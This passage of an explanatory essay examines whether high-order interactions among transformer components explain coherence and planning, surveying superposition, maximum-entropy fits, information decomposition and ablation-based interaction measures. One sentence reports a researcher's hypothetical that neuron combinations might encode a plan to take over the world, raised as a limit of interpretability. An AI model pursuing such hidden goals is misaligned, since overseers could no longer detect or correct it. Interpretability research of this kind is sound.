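# Do high-order interactions between neurons and layers explain the coherence and planning of large language models?

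## What is the claim, and what are its parts?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. This process does not obviously require foresight, yet current models produce text that stays coherent over many pages, and some of it looks planned, such as a line of verse that leads naturally to its rhyme.

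Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain such behaviour by working out which internal parts of a model do what. Some researchers suspect that it works at the wrong scale. In their view, coherence and planning come from many parts acting jointly, and the usual methods separate those parts before anyone can study how they act together. No single paper seems to set out this suspicion in full. There are several related arguments for it, which do not all concern the same thing.

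### How a transformer produces the next word

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this type of network in a form that makes its parts easier to analyze separately. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Two kinds of layer alternate. One kind, the attention layer, contains many attention heads. Each head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and copies information from the earlier positions in proportion to those weights. In "Mary put the book down because she was tired", a head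 at "she" might place most of its weight on "Mary".

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of those numbers and applies a non-linear function to it (the simplest, ReLU, turns negative values into zero). It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the latest position into a score for every possible next token. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can measure or change, such as a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

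Much of a transformer's computation is addition. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, and the residual stream at any depth is the original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues used this to rewrite a very small transformer, with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, as a sum of separate paths from input to output. One path captures which words tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). The others, one for each head, adjust the prediction based on an earlier word. A person can study each path alone and add up the results. They got this clean separation by leaving out feed-forward layers, with which they had had much less success.

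A transformer also has steps that are not additive. An attention head computes its weights by multiplying the vector at one position by the vector at another, then multiplies the content it copies by those weights. A neuron with a threshold can stay at zero when any one or two of its inputs are present and become active only when three are present together. Because dozens of layers each take in the results of such steps, a trained transformer is very unlikely to be additive throughout. We can't tell from the architecture how large the non-additive part is, or whether anything of interest depends on it.

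### Features and superposition

Researchers first hoped to find a single recognisable meaning for each neuron, but this failed for many neurons, so they turned to features. A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that represents something identifiable, such as a word or topic, and it may involve many neurons at once.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a small example: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". No neuron has a meaning by itself here, but a weighted sum of their activities is enough to recover each concept. For "cat", adding the activities of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting that of neuron 3 and halving the result gives 1 when the concept is "cat" and 0 when it is either of the other two. So a representation can be distributed over many neurons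 and still be entirely additive, with no need for interactions between them.

A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, and if each pair had its own concept, weighted sums could no longer separate all the concepts cleanly. This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which causes some interference between features. Polysemanticity only means that single neurons respond to several things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have polysemanticity without superposition, as the three-neuron code does.

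*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the smallest example of real superposition. It stores two features in a single number h, which is the strength of the first feature minus the strength of the second. The readout for the first feature is h with negative values set to zero, and the readout for the second is −h with negative values set to zero. If only the first feature is present, h is 1, and if only the second is present, h is −1. The readouts are correct in both cases. If both features are present, h is 0 and both features are lost. The arrangement is therefore useful when the features rarely occur together. Two independent features that each occur in 5% of inputs occur together in one input out of 400.

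Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that developed arrangements of this sort without anyone building them in. Given five features and two numbers to store them in, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon, when they were rare. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The failure when both features are present is a joint effect that neither feature produces alone, but it is a side effect of storage that training leaves in place. Finding joint effects inside a model therefore does not show that they do useful work.

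### Correlation is not interaction

A correlation is a statistical dependence between the activities of components. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the effects of smaller groups. Its order is the number of components or words involved, and "high-order" means three or more. People often confuse correlation with interaction, and two examples show how they differ.

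Suppose a network only adds, with output 2A + B + C, and its inputs A, B and C detect the words "New", "York" and "City". Neurons that pass these values along will be strongly correlated because the words tend to appear together in text. But the network contains no interactions, since raising A by one always raises the output by two, whatever the values of B and C.

The parity of three independent coin flips, which is 1 when the number of heads is odd and 0 otherwise, is an example of a third-order interaction. All three flips together determine the output, but it remains equally likely to be 0 or 1 if only one or two are known. Turning over any one coin always changes the output, but whether it goes up or down depends on both of the other coins. Correlations among the inputs don't reveal this interaction, because the flips are uncorrelated.

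Physicists and information theorists draw the distinction more carefully. In *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) separate the rules by which parts act on one another from the statistical patterns that result. They consider three magnets, each pointing up or down and each pushing the other two to point the opposite way. With only two directions available, at least two magnets must always match. The rules involve only pairs, yet the total dependence among the three magnets exceeds the sum of the three pairwise dependences. When the push is very strong, the magnets almost never all align, and the other six of the eight possible arrangements are about equally likely. The total dependence is then roughly 0.42 bits, while the pairwise dependences add up to roughly 0.25 bits.

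The same magnets have no high-order structure under another standard definition. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, defines order as the size of the largest group that the formula for the log-probability requires. For a system at equilibrium, this equals the order of the underlying rules, which is two for the magnets. A report of "high-order structure" therefore means little unless we know which definition it uses. Measuring only smaller groups can also miss real group mechanisms. In simulated systems with such mechanisms, *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) found group-level traces that measures of smaller groups could not detect.

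Pérez-Reche points out that the order of an interaction depends on the variables one chooses, which matters a good deal for neural networks. Omitting a variable that influences several others can create a many-part term among those that remain, and adding a suitable variable can reduce a many-part term to pairs. For example, an early layer might compute the parity of three inputs and store the answer as a single direction in the residual stream, which a later layer then uses. The later layer's response is an interaction of order three when described in terms of the inputs, but it depends on only one variable when described in terms of the parity feature. Both descriptions are correct, so a critic who counts neurons and a defender who counts features could examine the same model and report different orders. This probably explains some of the disagreement in this area.

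Observation alone generally cannot identify the mechanism that produced a pattern, as Pérez-Reche also stresses. Mechanisms are easier to test in language models than in ecosystems or brains, because researchers can set any activation to any value and run the model again.

### Three claims in one

The suspicion about joint action contains three separate claims. The existence claim is that language models contain high-order interactions. The dependence claim is that coherence and planning rely on those interactions, so that if only the interactions were removed, the text would become incoherent or unplanned. The erasure claim is that present techniques systematically remove the interactions, and that using the same techniques with more data or more care would not fix this.

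High-order interactions could exist in a model without its coherence depending on them. For example, whether a quotation is still open depends on whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd, which is a parity problem. Suppose a model solved this problem through a true high-order interaction among several neurons. If a researcher removed that interaction, the model would misplace some closing quotation marks, but its paragraphs might remain as coherent as before.

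A model's behavior can depend on high-order interactions without ordinary techniques erasing them. For example, a model might find its rhymes only when three attention heads act together. A researcher can replace the activity of all three heads with their activity on another prompt, do the same for each pair and each single head, and calculate how much of the effect comes from the three acting together. This is an ordinary technique applied to groups. It requires much more computation as groups grow, since ten heads form 1,023 groups, but it can still detect the interactions.

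Erasure could also be true and harmless, if the methods mostly discard interference like that in the two-feature example. Evidence for one claim therefore does not carry over to the next. Public arguments most often omit the justification for moving from "these networks are hard to interpret" to "their coherence depends on high-order interactions".

### The complex-systems argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the best-known case against taking models apart piece by piece in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They class language models with weather, organisms and minds as complex systems, in which countless weak non-linear connections among huge numbers of parts produce properties that a few parts would not show. They argue that interpretability should begin with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists study weather without following single molecules. They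 also argue that compressing the terabytes of weights in an advanced model into an explanation a person can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, loses the long tail of unusual cases, where the dangers tend to lie.

They also cite disappointing results from interpretability research. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, but the components the team identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful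 intent.

This is a persuasive warning against simple stories about single neurons, but it supports the dependence claim less than it seems to. "Many weak non-linear connections" need not be high-order interactions. The molecules of a thin gas collide almost entirely two at a time, yet the gas has a pressure and a temperature that no single molecule has. The failures also have several possible causes. For sparse autoencoders, Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that concepts may be spread too widely or that the model's operations may not rest on neat concepts at all. They also report that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers delete entire layers. This is hard to reconcile with coherence that depends on delicate cooperation among all layers, but it fits well with parts that back one another up. And the approach they favour, representation engineering, reads and adjusts patterns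 across many neurons, in practice often treating them as directions that can be added or subtracted.

Some critics argue more harshly that inspecting weights and activations is close to hopeless, because training scatters traces of the world through a network and gives them no reason to gather in one place. But this scattering rules out only some choices of unit of analysis, as the cat, chair and bread code shows. The critics have a better point about generation, where each sampled word returns to the model as input. An analysis of a single pass leaves out that connection.

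The closest published argument to the erasure claim is more technical. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that features combine by simple addition, but that networks also encode how to integrate features, in a second space compressed into the same neurons.

### The case for separable parts

The opposing view is that activations break down into features and that features combine into circuits, small algorithms one can trace. *On optimism for interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, states this view with confidence. Some direct evidence that features add comes from image models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) compared a network's activations for photographs of a cat, of a second subject, and of the two together, and found that the joint activation was close to the sum of the separate ones. The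 effect held up statistically over ten such examples and was absent from the raw pixels, so the network had produced it. Ten examples of paired images are still weak evidence about how a language model represents a plan that spans a paragraph.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a bolder version of the claim in October 2026, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He proposed that a much-cited neuron that fired for both cats and cars detects V shapes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reproduces the main figures. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) had one main job, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 sampled neurons in the older GPT-2 XL had one main meaning,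 compared with the 1.7% that Cammarata had made sense of in 2023. Mowshowitz cautions that the earlier and later percentages do not measure the same thing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

In his other objection, Nanda suggested that a neuron that recognises pointed objects might belong to a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with a neuron for socks. Perfect labels for every neuron would not rule this out. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion pairs and nearly five quadrillion groups of three. Cammarata hopes nobody will have to go through them, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on features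 and circuits, has been less sure. In a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he allowed that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

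## How is a high-order interaction defined and measured?

Researchers measure the joint action of components in three main ways. They can record how often each pattern of activity occurs and check how much of that structure is explained by pairs of components. They can measure how much information several components together provide about a target that none of them provides alone. Or they can switch components on and off and subtract the effects of smaller groups from those of larger ones. These methods often give different results for the same system because they measure different things.

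### Maximum-entropy models

Ten neurons that are each either active or silent can form 1,024 patterns. To find out whether pairs explain how often each pattern occurs, a researcher counts how often each neuron is active and how often each pair is active together. This takes only 55 numbers, 10 for the neurons and 45 for the pairs. Many probability distributions agree with those numbers, and the maximum-entropy model is the most random of them. It therefore contains no structure beyond what the single neurons and the pairs require. It has the form

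P(σ) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ hᵢσᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ )

where the second sum runs over all pairs. Here σᵢ is +1 if neuron i is active and −1 if it is silent, hᵢ is the neuron's own tendency to be active, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between neurons i and j, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A model with third-order interactions would have further terms, each with a product of three σ's.

Entropy, measured in bits, expresses how random a distribution is. Let S₁ be the entropy of the model that matches only the single neurons, S₂ the entropy of the model that also matches the pairs, and S the entropy of the real activity. Every additional constraint lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged, so the share of the structure that pairs explain is

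(S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S).

Suppose three neurons are each active half the time and always do the same thing. S₁ is then 3 bits, while S₂ and S are both 1 bit, so pairs explain 100% of the dependence among the neurons. Now suppose the first two neurons are independent and the third is active when exactly one of them is. Every pair is independent, so S₂ is still 3 bits although S is 2, and pairs explain 0% of the dependence. For the three magnets described earlier, the figure is 100%, because they push one another only in pairs.

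The best-known use of this method comes from neuroscience. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina during a film of natural scenes and divided the recording into windows of 20 milliseconds. Most pairs were weakly correlated, with 90% of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Treating the two cells of a typical pair as independent gave an error of only a few percent. For the whole population, the same assumption implied that ten cells would fire in the same window once every three weeks, but this happened several times a minute.

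The pairwise model explained about 90% of the structure in groups of ten cells, even though a discrepancy of that size might suggest high-order interactions. Weak pairwise influences add up because each cell responds to the sum of the influences from all the others, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, from 45 pairs among ten cells to 780 among forty. Strong collective order is therefore not enough to show that a system has high-order interactions, whether the system is a retina or a language model that writes coherent pages.

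### What a good pairwise fit can hide

The retinal result came from small groups, and Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, argued that such results will usually not carry over to large ones. Their measure of misfit is one minus the share that pairs explain. In small groups of mostly silent cells, Roudi and colleagues showed, the misfit is proportional to

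(N − 2) · p

where N is the number of cells and p is the average probability that a cell is active in one window. The misfit is zero for two cells, since a pairwise model of a single pair is exact. It stays small when activity is rare because three cells then seldom fire together, and a third-order term makes little difference to the statistics. This holds almost regardless of the true interactions. In simulated populations with explicit third-order terms and sparse activity, the misfit followed the predicted line closely up to ten cells.

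A good fit is informative about large populations only when the group size N is well above 1/p. In the retinal study, N was about 0.35/p. Schneidman and colleagues also extended their trend to larger groups and concluded that about 200 cells must be very strongly ordered. Roudi and colleagues objected that the extended curve makes total entropy fall as the population grows, which is mathematically impossible.

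The same problem would arise in a language model whose features are mostly inactive. If each feature were active on one token in a thousand, a pairwise model of a hundred features would probably fit well whether or not the features interacted in groups of three or more.

Later recordings support this warning. Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2011) found that pairwise models were no longer sufficient for about 100 retinal cells responding to natural stimuli, although a sparse set of low-order interactions still described the population. *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models* (Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi, 2024) confirmed that pairwise models are an excellent fit for groups of fewer than 20 cortical neurons. According to *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015), pairwise models also approximate strongly coupled random networks surprisingly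 well, so a good fit may not be specific to brains.

The distance between neurons can matter as well as the size of the group. Ohiorhenuan, Mechler and colleagues (2010), in *Sparse coding and high-order correlations in fine-scale cortical networks*, applied maximum-entropy models to groups of three to six neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised monkeys. When the neurons were more than 300 microns apart, the pairwise model fitted 79 of 80 groups of three. Within 300 microns, it fitted poorly in 5 of the 23 groups of three and 10 of the 15 larger groups. They called a fit poor if one minute of data was on average more than 32 times as likely under a perfect model as under the pairwise one.

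This is good evidence that high-order statistical structure exists in the cortex. But the system may not depend on it much, because the structure beyond pairs had little effect on how much information the neurons carried about the image. The structure might also come from cells that nobody recorded. Many of the close groups had positive pairwise terms and strongly negative third-order terms. According to *Uncovering hidden network architecture from spiking activities*, the original researchers suspected that unseen inhibitory neurons were supplying all three cells with the same input.

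Simple models can also hide real interactions. Suppose an output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and the data almost never include a case with both on. In the other three cases the output equals the sum of the inputs, so an additive model fits the data nearly perfectly. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (Safaai and Sabatini, 2026) reports that a response rule of this kind had a first-order score of 0.86 when one input combination was rare, and that the same rule had a score of 0.00 when all four were equally common.

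Safaai and Sabatini then turned to recordings from the hippocampus, choosing cases in which a first-order model predicted a neuron's activity well. When they gave every combination of inputs equal weight, about half of these cases no longer looked reliably first-order. They stress that this is not an estimate of how common interactions are, because they had selected the cases. But it means that an additive model can be accurate on ordinary text even if inputs interact on unusual text.

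### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition concerns what several sources reveal about a target. It starts from mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information from two sources into four parts. Redundancy (R) is available from either source. Unique information (U₁ and U₂) is available from only one of them. Synergy (S, which from here on no longer stands for entropy) is available only from both together. For sources X₁ and X₂ and target Y,

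I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

The standard example of synergy is XOR, the rule that the target is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. When the bits are independent coin flips, this is the parity example with two flips instead of three. Each flip alone provides 0 bits of information about the target, and both together provide 1 bit. Since no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero and the synergy must be 1 bit.

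In most cases the equations don't determine the synergy, because there are three of them for four unknowns. If the target is the AND of two independent bits (1 only when both are 1), each bit alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the target, and the two together provide 0.81. The synergy can then be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.50 bits, depending on how much of the 0.31 counts as redundant. Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy gives a synergy of 0.50.

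| Target | Bits from one input | Bits from both inputs | Synergy the equations allow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy of two identical bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| XOR of two independent bits | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AND of two independent bits | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 to 0.50 |
| Sum of two independent bits | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 to 1.00 |

Researchers have proposed many other definitions of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that some of the properties people want from a definition are incompatible, and that no definition seems best for every purpose. The amount of synergy a study reports therefore depends partly on which definition of redundancy it uses.

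The last row of the table matters even more here because a sum contains no interaction, yet it shows at least half a bit of synergy. Someone who knows that the first bit is 1 still cannot tell whether the total is 1 or 2. Riedl and Rosas propose counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for its task. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but a plain sum meets it. If two attention heads carry synergistic information about the next word, we still don't know whether the model does anything with their outputs besides adding them.

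The number of parts grows rapidly with the number of sources. With three sources, for example, some information may be available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together, and this counts as a separate part. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give 7,828,352. Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Estimating the parts also requires knowing how often each joint state occurs, and the number of joint states doubles with each additional on-off variable. For these reasons, researchers who measure synergy between attention heads have worked mainly with pairs.

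O-information avoids the explosion by giving up the detail. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, defined it for n variables, with no need to single out a target, as

Ω = (n − 2) · H(all) + Σ [ H(Xⱼ) − H(all except Xⱼ) ]

where H is entropy. It needs only 2n + 1 entropies, which is 21 for ten variables. It is always zero for two variables, so only larger groups can contribute. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. For three identical coin flips, every entropy in the formula is 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. For two independent flips and their XOR, the joint entropy is 2 bits, each variable has 1 and each pair has 2, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

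An O-information value near zero is ambiguous because the measure is a net balance. A system containing those two triples, with no connection between them, scores 1 − 1 = 0 although it has both redundancy and synergy. A negative value can be more informative because it indicates net synergy. Pérez-Reche describes a theorem about variables that do not interact but all respond, in the same fixed way, to one fluctuating influence with a bell-shaped distribution. Such variables can show redundancy but never synergy, so if a system does show synergy, an influence of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

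### Möbius inversion

Both of these approaches can work from recordings alone. Möbius inversion, in the form that matters here, needs interventions. A researcher changes every possible subset of a group of components, measures each subset's effect on the output, and subtracts whatever the smaller subsets already explain. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply it to attention heads. If v(A) is the effect of changing the components in A, the interaction coefficient of a group T is

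I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) · v(A)

where the sum runs over every subset A of T, including T itself, and |A| is the number of components in A. Changing nothing has no effect. For two components the formula reduces to the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

I(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2).

For three components it is

I(1,2,3) = v(1,2,3) − v(1,2) − v(1,3) − v(2,3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3).

The formula adds the single effects back because subtracting the three pairs removes each of them twice. The coefficients of a group and all its subgroups add up exactly to the group's joint effect. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. A dividend is the value that a coalition creates beyond what its smaller coalitions create.

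The sign of a coefficient is easy to misread. For example, an output might be 1 or 0 depending on two components. Removal starts with both components present and measures the drop in the output, while insertion starts with both absent and measures the rise.

| Rule | Intervention | First alone | Second alone | Both | Coefficient | Joint effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| AND | Removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Less than additive |
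| OR | Removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | More than additive |
| AND | Insertion | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | More than additive |
| OR | Insertion | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Less than additive |

When an output needs both components (AND), removing either one destroys it, so removing both does less harm than the two separate removals added together. When either component is enough (OR), the output is damaged only if both are removed, so joint removal does more harm than that sum. Extra harm from joint removal is therefore a sign that the components back each other up. Gong and colleagues use the OR pattern to search for backup heads, which tests of one head at a time can miss.

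Switching between removal and insertion always reverses the sign of the interaction for a pair, but not for every group. It can also change which orders of interaction appear. In an AND of three components, for example, insertion raises the output only when all three are in place, so the only non-zero coefficient is the third-order one, at +1. Under removal, deleting any one component brings the output to zero, so each component has a coefficient of +1, each pair has −1 and the group of three has +1.

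High-order interactions are hard to measure mainly because there are so many groups to test. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and more than 760 trillion groups of ten. Noise also increases with the order of the interaction. A tenth-order coefficient combines about a thousand measurements, and if their errors are independent and equal in size, its error is about 32 times that of a single measurement. An error that large could easily hide a small effect.

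Gong and colleagues use a method that needs very few runs to measure how one component relates to a chosen set. They measure the effect of removing the component from the intact model, then measure it again with the set already removed. The difference between the two effects equals the sum of the coefficients, of every order, that link the component to members of the set. Positive and negative coefficients can cancel, however, and the sum does not show which orders contributed.

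### The order depends on the units, the scale and the baseline

The order of an interaction depends on what the researcher counts as one component, as the stored parity feature showed. Suppose two neurons a and b can each be 0 or 1, and the output is 3ab. Inserting either neuron alone doesn't change the output, but inserting both raises it by 3, so the second-order coefficient is 3. If the researcher treats the product ab as a single feature, the same rise of 3 is a first-order effect. A researcher who treats a whole language model as one component will find no effects above first order.

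Recordings cannot always show which description is right. Safaai and Sabatini consider a third neuron whose activity equals the product of the other two neurons' activities in every recorded case. Those recordings cannot distinguish an output that depends on the third neuron from one that depends on the other two jointly. In a language model, a researcher could tell these possibilities apart by turning off the third neuron while leaving the other two on.

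The interaction coefficient also depends on the scale used for the output. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.01, and one component multiplies this by 4 and another by 5. The probability becomes 0.04 with the first, 0.05 with the second and 0.20 with both. The rises are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.19, which gives an interaction coefficient of 0.12. In base-10 logarithms, the rises are 0.60, 0.70 and 1.30, and the coefficient is zero.

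This problem is built into language models because they add up scores before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and each of two components adds 2 to the log-odds of the first word (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other word's). If the log-odds start at −4, the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12 with one component and to 0.50 with both, and the coefficient is about +0.28. If they start at 0, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with one component and to 0.98 with both, and the coefficient is about −0.28. Neither case has an interaction on the log-odds scale. Log-odds are therefore usually the better choice for components that write directly to the output, because an interaction on that scale can't come from the conversion to probabilities.

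Some interactions remain under any change of the output's scale that keeps larger outputs larger. In XOR, turning on the first input raises the output when the second is off and lowers it when the second is on, so no such change of scale can make the two effects equal.

Finally, the result depends on how ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. For example, suppose a neuron computes a + b − 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. When both inputs are 1, its output is 1. Setting a, b or both to 0 lowers the output by 1, so the coefficient is −1. If each input averages 0.5, setting one input to its average lowers the output by 0.5 and setting both lowers it by 1, so the coefficient is 0. The same neuron shows no interaction in the second test because a + b − 1 never falls below zero there, so the neuron's output is always just that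 sum.

A researcher can also use activity from a different prompt, or noise, as the baseline. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) replaces a missing image or text with random values that have the usual mean and spread, which keeps them in the range the model normally receives. None of these baselines is neutral. A component's activity may never be zero in practice, and an average may still carry some of the information the researcher meant to remove.

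Maximum-entropy models have a similar problem because their terms depend on how activity is coded. Roudi and colleagues show how to convert between coding silence as 0 and coding it as −1. If two neurons have a link of strength 4 and no individual terms in the first coding, they have a link of strength 1 and individual terms of 1 each in the second, and the probabilities are identical. Changing the coding cannot remove the highest-order term, but it can shift part of the structure to lower orders.

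It makes little sense, then, to ask for the order of a language model's interactions without further detail. Pérez-Reche suggests a more precise question: whether some simpler model M can reproduce a chosen property of the full model F closely enough. In symbols, F is reducible if the permitted simpler models include at least one for which

d( Φ(M), Φ(F) ) ≤ ε

where Φ picks out the property to preserve, d measures the discrepancy and ε is the largest discrepancy one will accept. To test whether coherence depends on high-order interactions, F would be the language model, the permitted models would have no interactions above second order among specified components, and Φ would be the coherence of the text they write. The answer could be different if Φ were the exact probability of every next token, since a model could misplace quotation marks and still write coherent paragraphs.

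## Does coherent text require high-order interactions between words?

Testing reducibility requires simpler models whose interactions stop at a chosen order. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built such models for text and used them to copy two text collections, so that words in the copies interact only in groups of limited size. They then trained an ordinary transformer on the real text and tracked how well it predicted the copies. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that language models learn high-order interactions between words. The way the copies work depends on how each layer of a transformer raises the order of interactions.

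### How layers build up interactions

The output of an attention head at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the content that the head copies from position j and aᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to that position. To get the weight, the head multiplies the vectors at i and j, raises e to the result, and divides by the total of the same quantity over all available positions. Each term in the sum therefore multiplies something that depends on words i and j by something that depends on word j. In the first layer, this is an interaction between two words.

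The head compares words only in pairs, but the amount it copies from one word depends on all of them, because each word's strength is divided by the total. Suppose "Mary" has a strength of 8 and all the other words together have 2, which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8. If the text also contains "Anna" with a strength of 8, the weight on "Mary" drops to 8/18, or about 0.44.

Once attention has brought information from several words to one position, the neurons there can combine it. A neuron that squares its input turns a + b + c into a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2ac + 2bc, which contains products of pairs of inputs. A neuron with a threshold can create a three-way interaction in a single step if it activates only when three inputs are present together. Later layers create higher-order interactions by multiplying quantities that are already products. For example, squaring ab + cd produces the term 2abcd,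 which involves four inputs.

Rende and colleagues used squaring because it raises the order by a known amount. They also replaced ordinary attention with factored attention, in which the weights depend on the positions of the words but never on the words themselves. They trained their models to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. With one layer, the scores of the candidates for missing word i are

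hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

where xⱼ stands for the word at position j, A holds the fixed weights between positions, and V converts a word of context into scores for the candidates. Each term links the missing word to one other word. Rende and colleagues count the missing word as a member of the group, so the order is 2.

A second layer, with squaring between the two, gives

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V [ xⱼ + ( Σₖ Bⱼₖ W xₖ )² ]

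where B and W are the first layer's versions of A and V. The separate xⱼ is there because a skip connection carries the original word past the first layer. Multiplying out the square produces products of two words, so a term can now link the missing word to two others, which makes the order 3. Every additional layer squares what it receives and so doubles the number of context words that one term can contain. A model with n layers squares n − 1 times, and its highest order is

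2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

| Layers | Squarings | Context words in one term | Highest order |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 33 |

They tested the formula on artificial sequences of 20 symbols with fourth-order interactions. A one-layer model did as well as the best possible pairwise model, a two-layer model did as well as the best third-order one, and a three-layer model recovered the true rule. The three-layer model learned in stages, with its loss (a measure of prediction error) levelling off at that of the best pairwise model, then at that of the best third-order model, before falling to the minimum. The weights of the last layer changed first, since the skip connections give that layer direct access to the symbols.

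The formula gives the highest possible order, but a network can't necessarily represent every interaction up to that order, because there are far more possible groups of words than weights. But twelve layers would allow orders up to 2,049, and an ordinary transformer also has thresholds and divisions that the formula leaves out. Depth therefore puts no practical limit on the order of interactions between words, and the important question is how much of this capacity a trained model uses.

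### Three-way matching in one attention layer

A single layer is more limited. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two tasks on a list of N whole numbers. In Match2, the network must decide for each number whether adding some number from the list gives a multiple of M. In Match3, it must decide whether adding some two numbers from the list does. With M = 10 and the list 2, 5, 3, 8, the Match3 answer is yes for 2, 5 and 3, because they add up to 10, and no for 8.

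One small attention head can solve Match2. It represents each number x as the angle 2πx/M and computes the cosine of the sum of two angles, which is largest exactly when the two numbers add up to a multiple of M. Match3 is much harder. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer can solve it only if the product of the number of heads, the dimension of each head and the bits of precision grows almost in proportion to N.

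The proof models the layer's computation as a conversation between two people who each hold part of the list. Each person can add up their own part of a head's weighted sum and send only the total, so if the layer is small, they need to exchange only a short message. But they could also use a solution to Match3 to find out whether two sets, one held by each person, have a member in common. In the worst case, that requires exchanging about one bit for every possible member, so a small layer can't solve Match3. The division in the attention formula doesn't help much, because it uses a single total over all the words instead of a separate check for each group of three.

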